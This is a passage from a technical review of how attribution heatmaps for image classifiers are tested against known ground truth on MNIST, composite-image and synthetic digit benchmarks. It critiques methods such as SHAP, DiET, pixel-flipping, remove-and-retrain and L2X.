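where S₁₂ is the covariance between the horizontal and vertical positions of the ink, and S₂₂ is the variance of its vertical position.

They can then thin all the strokes of a digit by about 70%, thicken them by about 100%, or change one place by breaking a stroke or making it swell. Swelling moves every point r within a radius R of a chosen centre r₀:

r → r₀ + (r − r₀) · (‖r − r₀‖ / R)^(γ − 1)

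with γ = 7 in the published data. The designer knows exactly what changed and where, but not which ink makes the digit an 8.

Training a network to separate swollen digits from normal ones would restore part of the ground truth, because each swollen digit differs from its normal version only at the swollen spot. But the rest of the digit may still matter. Handwriting varies in thickness, so the network may need to compare the spot with other strokes to detect unusual thickness, just as it needed the shared pixels to estimate the gain.

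In *Causal Generative Explainers Using Counterfactual Inference*, Taylor-Melanson, Sadeghi and Matwin (2024) used a later version of the data, in which thickness, intensity and slant can be adjusted and thicker digits tend to be brighter. They trained generative networks to redraw a digit in the same handwriting with one property changed, and computed SHAP maps for the redrawn digits.

Their example for thickness is a 4. Regions that count for a 4 often count against a 9, and Taylor-Melanson and colleagues report that greater thickness makes the two digits easier to confuse. But they describe the change in the map inconsistently. In the text, they say the positive regions are stronger and clearer in thin digits, while in the caption they say positive attributions for the 4 grow with thickness.

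Even a clear trend would be hard to interpret. SHAP values add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and its average output. If thickening a digit leaves the output unchanged, the same total is spread over more ink, so doubling the stroke width roughly halves the average score per pixel. The map then looks weaker even though the output is the same. Comparing the total attribution on each stroke would avoid this problem.

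Taylor-Melanson and colleagues also computed the smallest set of pixels sufficient to keep the classification. Thin digits needed larger sets than thick ones, and dim digits needed larger sets than bright ones. They think intensity probably explains both results. Each map is an example from a single digit, and the networks that drew the digits may have introduced other changes. Without ground truth, we cannot tell whether a map changed because the classifier responded differently or because the attribution method failed.

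### Hard MNIST and its large digit

In composite images, a digit appears among other content, and the whole digit is the ground truth. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) uses a dataset called Hard MNIST, in which a large digit appears at a random position on a coloured background, along with smaller digits and patches of noise. The large digit determines the label, so all its pixels count as signal and everything else is a distractor.

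They define the signal formally as the smallest mask m that meets two conditions:

p(y | x ⊙ m) = p(y | x)

p(y | x ⊙ (1 − m)) = p(y)

Here y is the label and ⊙ multiplies the image by the mask, pixel by pixel. The pixels inside the mask must contain all the information about the label, and the pixels outside must contain none.

The pixels of the large digit do not quite meet the second condition. Cutting them out of a coloured background leaves a digit-shaped hole, which still shows what the digit was. The key also excludes the blank areas that distinguish a 3 from an 8.

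Bhalla and colleagues prove that an ideal masking method finds the signal if the classifier is Bayes-optimal and tolerates the erasure of distractors. The proof also requires a non-redundant signal, meaning that the smallest mask that is enough to identify the class leaves nothing outside it that reveals the class. The clean 8 and 3 on the small grid fail this requirement. Either gap pixel is enough to identify the class, but the signal must include both, because a gap pixel left outside the mask would reveal the class. Handwritten digits are highly redundant in this way, so the proof probably does not apply to them.

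Their own method, Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET), alternates between two steps. It searches for the smallest set of pixels that preserves the network's output when a uniform colour covers the rest, then retrains the network so that covering the other pixels changes its output less.

To score a map, they took as many top-ranked pixels as the large digit contains and computed the intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in either. For two sets of equal size and a precision of p, this is

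IoU = p / (2 − p)

The last column of the table shows approximate precision, calculated from the average scores with this formula. FullGrad combines the gradient with contributions from the bias terms of every layer. B-cos networks have an architecture that makes their weights usable as a heatmap.

| Method | IoU | Approximate precision |
|---|---|---|
| B-cos network | 0.465 | 0.63 |
| DiET | 0.461 | 0.63 |
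| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.295 | 0.46 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.40 |
| Plain gradient | 0.117 | 0.21 |
| SHAP | 0.036 | 0.07 |

Bhalla and colleagues say that SHAP did about as well as random maps. Grad-CAM and FullGrad tended to highlight the centre of the digit, while the gradient and SmoothGrad marked edges and scattered background pixels.

The methods in the top two rows explain different networks from the rest. A B-cos network is a separate model, and DiET's map explains the retrained network. That network gave the same prediction as the original on 99.6% of images, but it may still use different features, and there is some evidence of a difference. When a uniform colour covered everything except the large digit, the original network's predicted probabilities changed about four times as much as the retrained network's (0.107 against 0.027). Either the original network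 used some of the surroundings or the uniform colour itself disrupted its predictions. Either way, DiET's better score does not show that it explains the original network more accurately than FullGrad does.

Bhalla and colleagues ran a more convincing check on a second dataset in the same study. They added a faint patch of noise to every normal chest X-ray and none to the X-rays with pneumonia. When they moved the patches to the pneumonia images, accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, so the network was clearly relying on the patch. The equivalent check for Hard MNIST would be to replace the large digit with another while keeping the background, and then to replace only the small digits.

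### A rule that picks the digit

Narayanan and Bergen (2026), in *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks*, make the choice of digit depend on a rule. Each image has three channels of 56 × 56 pixels, divided into four quadrants the size of an MNIST digit. The generator draws a side at random and fills the channels as follows:

| Channel | Digit | Position | When it sets the label |
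|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any digit | All four quadrants | Never |
| 2 | An even digit | Both quadrants on the chosen side | If the side is right |
| 3 | An odd digit | Both quadrants on the chosen side | If the side is left |

For example, if the side is right and the digits are 8, 2 and 5, the label is 2.

Narayanan and Bergen tested a prototype network, which classifies an image by comparing parts of it with stored examples from the training data. Their version, which compares each channel separately, reached 97.8% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for a standard network and 68.5% for a prototype network that compares all channels jointly. In the example above, the three most influential prototypes all showed a 2 in channel 2, as the rule requires. The final weights also mostly ignored channel 1.

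Two classes had unexpected prototypes. For class 8, the prototype that most often scored highest showed a 2, which Narayanan and Bergen think may be because the two digits have similar shapes. For class 5, it showed an empty quadrant. An empty quadrant on the right indicates that the label is odd, but it cannot distinguish a 5 from a 1, 3, 7 or 9, so the network must also use other prototypes to recognise a 5.

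Testing heatmaps on these images would require deciding whether the unused digit in channel 3 is relevant. In the example, the identity of the 5 doesn't affect the label, but its position on the right shows that the label is even. A network could determine the side from channel 3 and the digit from channel 2. A faithful map would then mark part of the 5, which would count as an error under a key containing only the 2.

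The two quadrants on the chosen side also show the same digit, so they are as redundant as the two gap pixels of a clean 8. A tester would have to remove one copy at a time to find out whether the network uses both.

### Backgrounds and positions in ChaosMining

*ChaosMining* uses small photographs instead of digits, but it varies the surroundings more systematically. Each image contains a 32 × 32 pixel picture from CIFAR-10, which has ten everyday classes such as cats and trucks, on a 224 × 224 pixel background. The background is random noise or a photograph of flowers, and the picture is either always in the centre or at a random position. The picture determines the label and covers only 2% of the image.

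The benchmark covers eight network architectures and four attribution methods: the plain gradient, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, and occlusion of square patches. Two of the architectures, AlexNet and VGG13, never did better than chance. For the others, both the networks and the attribution methods did better with flowers than with random noise, and better with fixed positions than with random ones. The gradient usually scored highest.

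In XAI-TRIS, by contrast, correlated backgrounds usually lowered the scores, probably because most of its tasks mix the background into the shape. The surrounding pixels then act as suppressors, which a model can use to cancel the noise in the shape. ChaosMining pastes the picture over the background, so the picture contains no background noise to cancel.

The attribution scores may also be better because the networks are more accurate. In a separate experiment on mathematical formulas with many irrelevant inputs, all the attribution methods improved when the network predicted more accurately. Measuring the effect of the background on the methods alone would require comparing networks of equal accuracy.

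The scoring rule is also sensitive to isolated pixels. It takes the 1,024 highest-scoring pixels, draws the smallest rectangle around them, and computes the IoU of this rectangle with the picture's true position. If the picture is in the centre and 1,023 of the pixels are correct, but one lies in a corner of the image, the rectangle measures 128 × 128 pixels and the IoU is only 1/16, although the precision is 99.9%. The benchmark smooths the maps first, which makes isolated pixels less likely but does not rule them out.

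Occlusion beat the gradient when the background was a flower photograph and the picture was in the centre. *ChaosMining* suggests that patches suit structured backgrounds because neighbouring pixels belong together. The patch grid may also have helped. Occlusion used 49 square patches. If these tile the image in seven rows of seven, each measures 32 × 32 pixels and the middle one exactly covers the centred picture, whereas a picture at a random position would usually overlap four patches.

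### Which strokes of the digit

Exchanging one object at a time in a composite shows which digit a network reads, but not which strokes of that digit it uses.

The gap can make the scores misleading. Suppose a network recognises the large digit from half of its pixels and ignores the other half. A faithful map ranks the used half first. If small errors in the map put background pixels ahead of the unused half, the precision is ½ and the IoU is 1/3, below the 0.389 of FullGrad in Hard MNIST. A program that finds the largest digit and fills in its outline would score 1 without using the network.

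One remedy is to replace the large handwritten digit in a composite with one of the line figures by Poels and Menkovski. Swapping whole figures would show which figure the network responds to, and leaving out single lines would show which parts of it matter. For real handwriting, the closest equivalent is to break one stroke of the large digit at a chosen place with the tools of Castro and colleagues and record the change in log-odds. However, a small break may barely change the log-odds even if the network uses that stroke, because the ink on either side still shows where the stroke runs.

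## Handwritten MNIST digits, where no answer key exists

A designer decided what would determine the label for the artificial digits, and even for the composite images. MNIST contains only scanned digits and their labels. Nobody knows which pixels make a particular scan an 8, so researchers judge a heatmap by changing the pixels it marks and observing how the classifier responds.

### What the template test loses

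Handwriting has no fixed template. One writer closes the upper loop of an 8 at a pixel that another leaves blank, so no single list of gap pixels can serve as a mask. MNIST-1D also moves its templates, but anyone can rerun its generator to recover their positions. In handwriting, the closest rival digit also varies from image to image. When Bach and colleagues altered MNIST digits until the network changed its answer, different 7s turned into different digits, as did different 8s. A designer would therefore have to choose a rival and draw a mask for each image.

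The pixels of a pen stroke also light up together, whereas each pixel on the small grid flipped independently. Suppose three pixels of a stroke are always equal, and each on its own favours an 8 with odds of 9 to 1. Adding their log-odds gives 6.6, or odds of 729 to 1. But the three pixels contain no more information than one, so the correct odds are still 9 to 1. A key of per-pixel log-odds would therefore be wrong even if we knew each pixel's probabilities exactly. MNIST pixels depend strongly on each other. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) approximated the images around any given digit with a flat surface of 30 dimensions, although each image has 784 pixels.

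The process that generated the handwritten MNIST digits is unknown, so nobody can compute the Bayes-optimal classifier and use it to check a network's log-odds for a single digit. In MNIST-1D, a tester can also redraw the noise around a digit to find out whether a network relied on the template or the padding, but handwritten MNIST has no generator that would allow this test.

Finally, MNIST has no bit-flip noise to prepare a network for altered images. If the output drops after a tester erases parts of a stroke, the cause may be the lost evidence, or it may be that the altered image is unlike the images the network was trained on.

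Bach and colleagues tried a rough replacement for the missing key. For each pixel p, they calculated how much of the ink at p in the training set belongs to digit k:

dₖ(p) = (ink at p in all images of k) / (ink at p in all images)

Their LRP heatmaps for digit k often gave high positive scores to ink where this share was high, even when the image showed a different digit. But the share cannot represent missing ink. For clean templates of the 8 and the 3, the share for the 8 is 1 at the gap pixels and ½ at the lit pixels the two digits have in common, which correctly ranks the gap pixels higher. The share for the 3 is 0 at the gap pixels, although their darkness is the only evidence for a 3.

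### Flipping pixels in order of relevance

Pixel-flipping tests a heatmap on the network itself. Bach and colleagues used a network with three hidden layers of 1,296 units and 99.2% accuracy. They coded ink as 1 and blank paper as −1 so that blank pixels could also receive relevance. Flipping a pixel means reversing its sign.

1. Compute the LRP heatmap of an image for one digit class.
2. Sort the pixels by their scores.
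3. Flip the pixels in that order, a few at a time.
4. After each step, record the network's predictions.

In the worked examples, each step flipped 1% of the pixels, or about eight, and the procedure stopped when the predicted digit changed. Bach and colleagues also averaged the predictions over about a thousand 3s and a thousand 4s:

| Pixels flipped first | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest scores for the correct digit | Its predicted score fell sharply |
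| Scores closest to zero | Its predicted score fell very slowly |
| Blank pixels with high scores for the correct digit | Its predicted score fell fast, and 3s turned into 8s |
| Lowest scores for a chosen wrong digit | 3s became 8s for part of the range, while 4s became only somewhat more like 9s |

The 4s became noisy blobs on sticks, which the network did not clearly classify as 9s. The result for blank pixels explains why Bach and colleagues refused to use a digit's ink as an answer key. That key would have counted relevance on the blank left side of a 3 as an error, even though filling in those pixels changed the network's answer.

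The change from 3 to 8 is stronger evidence than the fall in the score for the correct digit. Unfamiliar images could lower the network's confidence in any digit, but unfamiliarity alone would not particularly favor 8. The network was also better prepared for flips than most because it was trained on images with 10% salt-and-pepper noise, which flips roughly 40 pixels in a nearly binary image. But those flips were scattered at random, while flips in order of relevance tend to cluster where a stroke begins or ends.

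Bach and colleagues acknowledged that digits slightly favour their method. The task depends on shape and is easy to learn, and what a network learns from digits may be closer to human perception than what it learns from photographs.

### Swapping regions between two classes

Flipping can leave an image that resembles no digit. In *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) instead replaced pixels with plausible ones from another class. For each pair of digits, they trained a cycle-GAN, a pair of networks that translate images of one class into another and back. For example, it can turn a real 3 into a matching 8. They kept the result, called the counterfactual, only if the classifier gave the new digit a probability of at least 0.8.

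To score a heatmap, they copied the region it marks from the real image into the counterfactual. If the region contains what made the image a 3, the hybrid should be a 3 again. They measured

Δ = P(3 | hybrid) − P(3 | counterfactual)

for a series of regions, from the few highest-scoring pixels to the whole image. The score is the area under the curve of Δ against the size of the region, so a method does well if a small region restores the original class.

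On the small grid, the counterfactual of a clean 3 would be the clean 8, and copying the two dark gap pixels back would restore the 3. Comparing each image with its counterfactual therefore identifies the discriminative pixels, which MNIST does not provide, but only if the translation changes nothing else. The method also takes a lot of computation, because MNIST required 45 networks and each took about five days to train on one graphics processor.

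Eckstein and colleagues also used the counterfactual as the baseline in the attribution methods. On MNIST, this raised the score of integrated gradients from 0.77 to 0.83 and that of Grad-CAM from 0.52 to 0.73, while random maps scored 0.46. But the difference between the original image and the counterfactual scored 0.84, which tied for the best result. With a second classifier, a ResNet, this difference image beat every attribution method. The difference image does not use the classifier's gradients or activations, so a high score on MNIST is weak evidence that a method has found what the classifier uses. Eckstein and colleagues explain the result by saying that MNIST is simple and the translation often changes little in the image. On microscope images of synapses, a harder dataset, the difference image scored 0.63 and the best attribution method scored 0.79.

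The way they processed the copied region may also matter on such small images. To avoid visible seams, they closed gaps in the region with a 10-pixel window and blurred its edges with a Gaussian filter 11 pixels wide. They report no separate settings for MNIST. If they used the same settings there, the blur would have spread a mark on a single stroke over much of the 28 × 28 image.

### Removing pixels and retraining

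In 2019, Hooker and colleagues instead proposed training a new network on the unfamiliar images. Their test, remove-and-retrain, computes a heatmap for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring pixels with an uninformative value, and trains the network again from scratch. If the heatmaps found the important pixels, the new network should be much less accurate. Many popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

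*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this result but disputes what it means. The paper argues that remove-and-retrain requires a heatmap to mark all the information about the label, whereas a heatmap should mark only what the original network used. The retrained network can learn from redundant pixels that the original did not use.

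Cai and colleagues also find a problem with the signs of the scores. The test removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so those with negative scores stay in place, and these can be informative. Suppose a vertical stroke appears in every 1 and every 7 but in no other digit, and the heatmaps give it positive scores in the 1s and negative scores in the 7s. The test then removes the stroke from the 1s and keeps it in the 7s, so any image that still has the stroke must be a 7. With ten equally frequent digits, the stroke's information about whether a digit is a 7 rises from 0.27 to 0.47 bits, the maximum possible. They prove that this kind of increase occurs under fairly general conditions.

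A pixel can even receive a negative score for a digit that it supports. Let cₖ be the pixel's contribution to the network's score for digit k, before the softmax. The pixel lowers the probability of a 7 if

exp(c₇) < Σ over k ≠ 7 of qₖ · exp(cₖ)

where qₖ is the probability of digit k without the pixel, given that the digit is not a 7. If 1 is the only plausible rival, a pixel that adds 1 to the score for 7 and 2 to the score for 1 makes a 7 less likely.

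Cai and colleagues' remedy is to keep the highest-scoring pixels and remove the rest. Hooker and colleagues had already tried this and said it distinguished poorly between methods. Cai and colleagues reply that the 2019 comparison mixed signed heatmaps with heatmaps of absolute values, which exaggerated the differences in the original test. They also propose adjusting only the network's last layer instead of retraining the whole network. This keeps the network closer to the one being tested and can be about 100 times faster.

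*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), an extended version of the paper, gives the accuracies on MNIST after replacing 90% of the pixels. The original network was 99.0% accurate.

| Test | Better if | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove highest scores, retrain | Low | 78.6% | 88.9% | 89.3% | 97.0% |
| Keep highest scores, retrain | High | 78.6% | 94.4% | 97.3% | 99.0% |
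| Keep highest scores, adjust last layer | High | 32.9% | 59.2% | 74.2% | 96.5% |
| Remove largest absolute scores, adjust last layer | Low | 32.9% | 22.1% | 23.1% | 11.4% |

Integrated gradients ranks last in the first test and first in the other three. Cai and colleagues count this in favour of their tests, because they expect on theoretical grounds that integrated gradients will beat SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad will beat the plain gradient. This reasoning is somewhat circular, since such a test is meant to check whether the theory holds in practice.

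The figures for integrated gradients may have a simpler cause. Only about 150 of the 784 pixels in an average MNIST image contain ink. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, so replacing the 90% of pixels with the largest absolute scores leaves a blank image. The reported accuracy fits this explanation. It was 11.35% in all five repetitions, which is the share of 1s in the test set, and a network that receives only blank images can do no better than always answer 1. Using a copy of the input image as the heatmap would give the same perfect result.

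The same arithmetic affects the first test. Random removal leaves about 15 inked pixels. Removing the pixels that integrated gradients scores highest takes away the positive ones, then the black ones, whose removal has no effect, and leaves the 78 lowest-scoring pixels. If half the ink has negative scores, about 75 inked pixels remain, five times as many as after random removal. Keeping the 78 highest-scoring pixels preserves a similar amount of ink. Much of the difference between integrated gradients and the random maps, in both directions, could therefore come from how much ink is left rather than from which strokes the method scores highest. Cai and colleagues did not include a copy of the input as a control.

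It is fairer to compare the first two tests for the same method. Cai and colleagues suggest that, for an effective method, accuracy should be higher after keeping the highest scores than after removing them. All three methods meet this condition, but their order is different. The gap is 8.0 percentage points for SmoothGrad, 5.5 for the gradient and only 2.0 for integrated gradients. This shows how much the ranking depends on the test. It does not show that integrated gradients is the worst of the three, because accuracies so close to the 99% limit leave little room for a gap.

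### When the choice of pixels reveals the digit

Retraining has another weakness, which is clearest for methods that learn to select pixels. L2X and INVASE jointly train a selector network, which chooses a few pixels of each image, and a predictor network, which classifies the digit from those pixels alone. If the predictor succeeds, the selected pixels seem to contain the evidence for the digit.

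Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained L2X to select a single pixel from each MNIST image. The predictor still reached 96.0% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for a network that received the whole image. The selector receives the whole image, so it can recognise the digit and use the pixel's position as a code, such as one position for a 3 and another for an 8. The 784 positions are more than enough to encode ten digits. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the features determine the class and there are at least as many features as classes, one selected feature is always enough for such a code.

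Retraining cannot expose the code, because a new predictor can learn it from the same images. Jethani and colleagues therefore trained an evaluator, EVAL-X, on images in which each pixel had a 50% chance of being visible, regardless of the digit. They also built a selector, REAL-X, whose predictor trains on random selections in the same way. Their control, BASE-X, resembles REAL-X but trains its selector and predictor together.

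| Selector | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

BASE-X also showed signs of a code, since it selected few or no pixels for 1s and 7s. INVASE seems to have had a different problem and chose much the same pixels for every digit.

The evaluator's training images had about 392 visible pixels, give or take 14, so none had only one. The 11.4% for L2X therefore depends on how the evaluator extrapolates. The comparison also favours REAL-X, because REAL-X is optimised to score well with a predictor trained the same way as the evaluator.

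Ordinary heatmaps do not learn a code, but they may still reveal the digit. In the tests by Cai and colleagues, the heatmap explains a particular digit, so which pixels remain can depend on that digit. This may be partly why a network retrained on the top 10% of pixels from integrated gradients did as well as the original. Running the same images through an evaluator trained on random selections would help to find out.

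### A network whose heatmaps show the number 42

So far we have assumed that a heatmap reflects how a network classifies real digits. Anders and colleagues showed that the heatmap can change even when the network's outputs on real digits don't. The top left pixel of every MNIST image is black. If we add 1,000 times that pixel's brightness to a network's output, the output stays the same for every image in the dataset, but a gradient map now shows a bright corner. We can do the same with correlated pixels. The two gap pixels of clean 8s and 3s are always equal, so we can add any multiple of x₁ − x₂ to the output without changing it for any clean image.

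Anders and colleagues prove a general version for smooth classifiers. Suppose the data lie on a surface with d dimensions in a space of D pixels. Then for any image we choose, there is another classifier that gives identical outputs on the data but has a heatmap close to that image. With scores scaled to between −½ and ½, the mean squared difference between the heatmap and the chosen image is at most d/D. For MNIST, with d = 30 and D = 784, that is about 0.04. The proof covers the gradient, gradient times input and the basic form of LRP.

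To try this in practice, they took a trained network g and trained a second network g̃ to minimise

Σ ‖g(x) − g̃(x)‖² + γ · Σ ‖h(x) − t‖²

where h(x) is the heatmap of g̃ and the target t is a picture of the number 42. The first term keeps the outputs the same, the second pulls the heatmaps towards the target, and γ sets the balance between them. On MNIST, the original network had an accuracy of 98.97%. The manipulated networks, one for each of four methods including integrated gradients, had accuracies between 98.84% and 98.96%. Across the datasets, the structural similarity between the new heatmaps and the target was about 0.8, where 1 means identical.

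These networks were deliberately manipulated, but ordinary training leaves the same directions undetermined. The heatmaps were also computed correctly. The manipulated network's gradient has the shape of a 42 because it describes changes that never occur in real digits. Bit-flip noise on template digits prevents much of this, because it sometimes lights the corner pixel and sometimes makes the two gap pixels differ. A network with such added terms would then make worse predictions on its training data.

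As a remedy, Anders and colleagues estimate the data surface from the nearest training images and project the gradient onto it, keeping only the part that lies along the surface. The projected heatmaps of the original and manipulated networks were similar, and attempts to manipulate the projected heatmaps were much less successful.

The projection also removes information that a tester may want. For clean 8s and 3s, it changes the earlier classifier's weights on the two gap pixels from (8, 0) to (4, 4). The new map correctly describes how the output varies among real digits, but it no longer shows that the classifier does not use the lower pixel.

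### More than one sufficient set of pixels

Some methods look for a small set of pixels that is enough to preserve the classifier's decision, rather than scoring every pixel. *EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) trains a small network for each image to produce a mask. The masked image must keep the original label and produce similar probabilities and internal activations, while the mask should be small and in one piece. The label must also stay the same when random noise replaces everything outside the mask. The paper applies the method to networks trained on MNIST and on ImageNet.

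In one ImageNet example, the network still classified the image as a dog when a mask kept about 5% of the pixels. Its confidence rose from 0.26 on the full image to 0.53 on the masked one. In a picture of several zucchini, the mask kept one of them, and confidence rose from 0.59 to 0.89. A mask that kept a different zucchini might have worked equally well. Suhail and colleagues acknowledge that a network learns many decision rules and that any one of them may be enough to classify a given image.

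The two gap pixels of an 8 are ambiguous in the same way. A method that returns only the upper pixel and one that returns only the lower pixel can each pass a sufficiency test, but both answers are incomplete if the classifier uses both pixels.

The size of the mask depends on the settings as well as on the network. In the examples that Suhail and colleagues compare with Grad-CAM, the weight on small masks varies by image, from 5.3 to 80. They show that lower weights produce masks that cover most of the object. Comparing mask sizes would therefore require the same settings for all images, or a rule for choosing them without looking at the result.

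On MNIST, a black pixel has the same value whether a mask keeps it or sets it to zero, so the size penalty favors leaving it out. Only the test with random noise rewards a mask for including the blank left side of a 3.

### Do rankings carry over?

A direct answer would require ranking the same methods on template digits, where the answer key is known, and on MNIST. Eckstein and colleagues come close, because they applied their swapping test both to MNIST and to artificial images of simple shapes. In Disc-A, the network must tell whether the number of triangles is odd or even. In Disc-B, each image contains two of three possible shapes, and the network must name the missing one. The scores below are for the conventional versions of five methods, which don't use the counterfactual as a baseline.

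| Method | MNIST | Disc-A | Disc-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Gradient times input | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Random map | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The rank correlation with MNIST is 0.82 for Disc-A and −0.82 for Disc-B. Eckstein and colleagues do not report these correlations, and five methods are too few for precise values, but the reversal is clear. Grad-CAM goes from last place to first. Both artificial datasets contain similar shapes of similar sizes, so the type of image cannot explain the reversal. The datasets differ in the rule that defines their classes. An artificial benchmark may therefore predict the ranking on MNIST only if its classes differ from one another in a similar way to handwritten digits. Eckstein and colleagues used the swapping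 score rather than a known answer key on all three datasets, so the comparison cannot show which ranking is correct.

Jethani and colleagues also tested the same four selectors on artificial data with eleven features, where the sign of the last feature decides which of the others determine the label. REAL-X selected the last feature every time, while the other three methods selected it in 24% to 62% of cases. REAL-X also found the largest share of the relevant features, although it included more irrelevant ones than INVASE and BASE-X. Its first place on MNIST thus agrees with a test against known features. The order of the other three was less stable. L2X was far behind on MNIST but came second in accuracy with the evaluator on one of the three artificial datasets.

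A small comparison between MNIST-1D and MNIST is also possible, because Sattarzadeh and colleagues and Cai and colleagues separately ran a keep-and-retrain test on integrated gradients and the plain gradient. Integrated gradients beat the plain gradient by about 15 percentage points on MNIST-1D and about 5 on MNIST. Its advantage did not extend to every network. On ImageNet, Cai and colleagues measured the area between the accuracy curves for keeping and removing the most relevant pixels, where a larger area is better. Integrated gradients reached 21.5 for a convolutional network but only 3.3 for a vision transformer, for which SmoothGrad reached 14.4.
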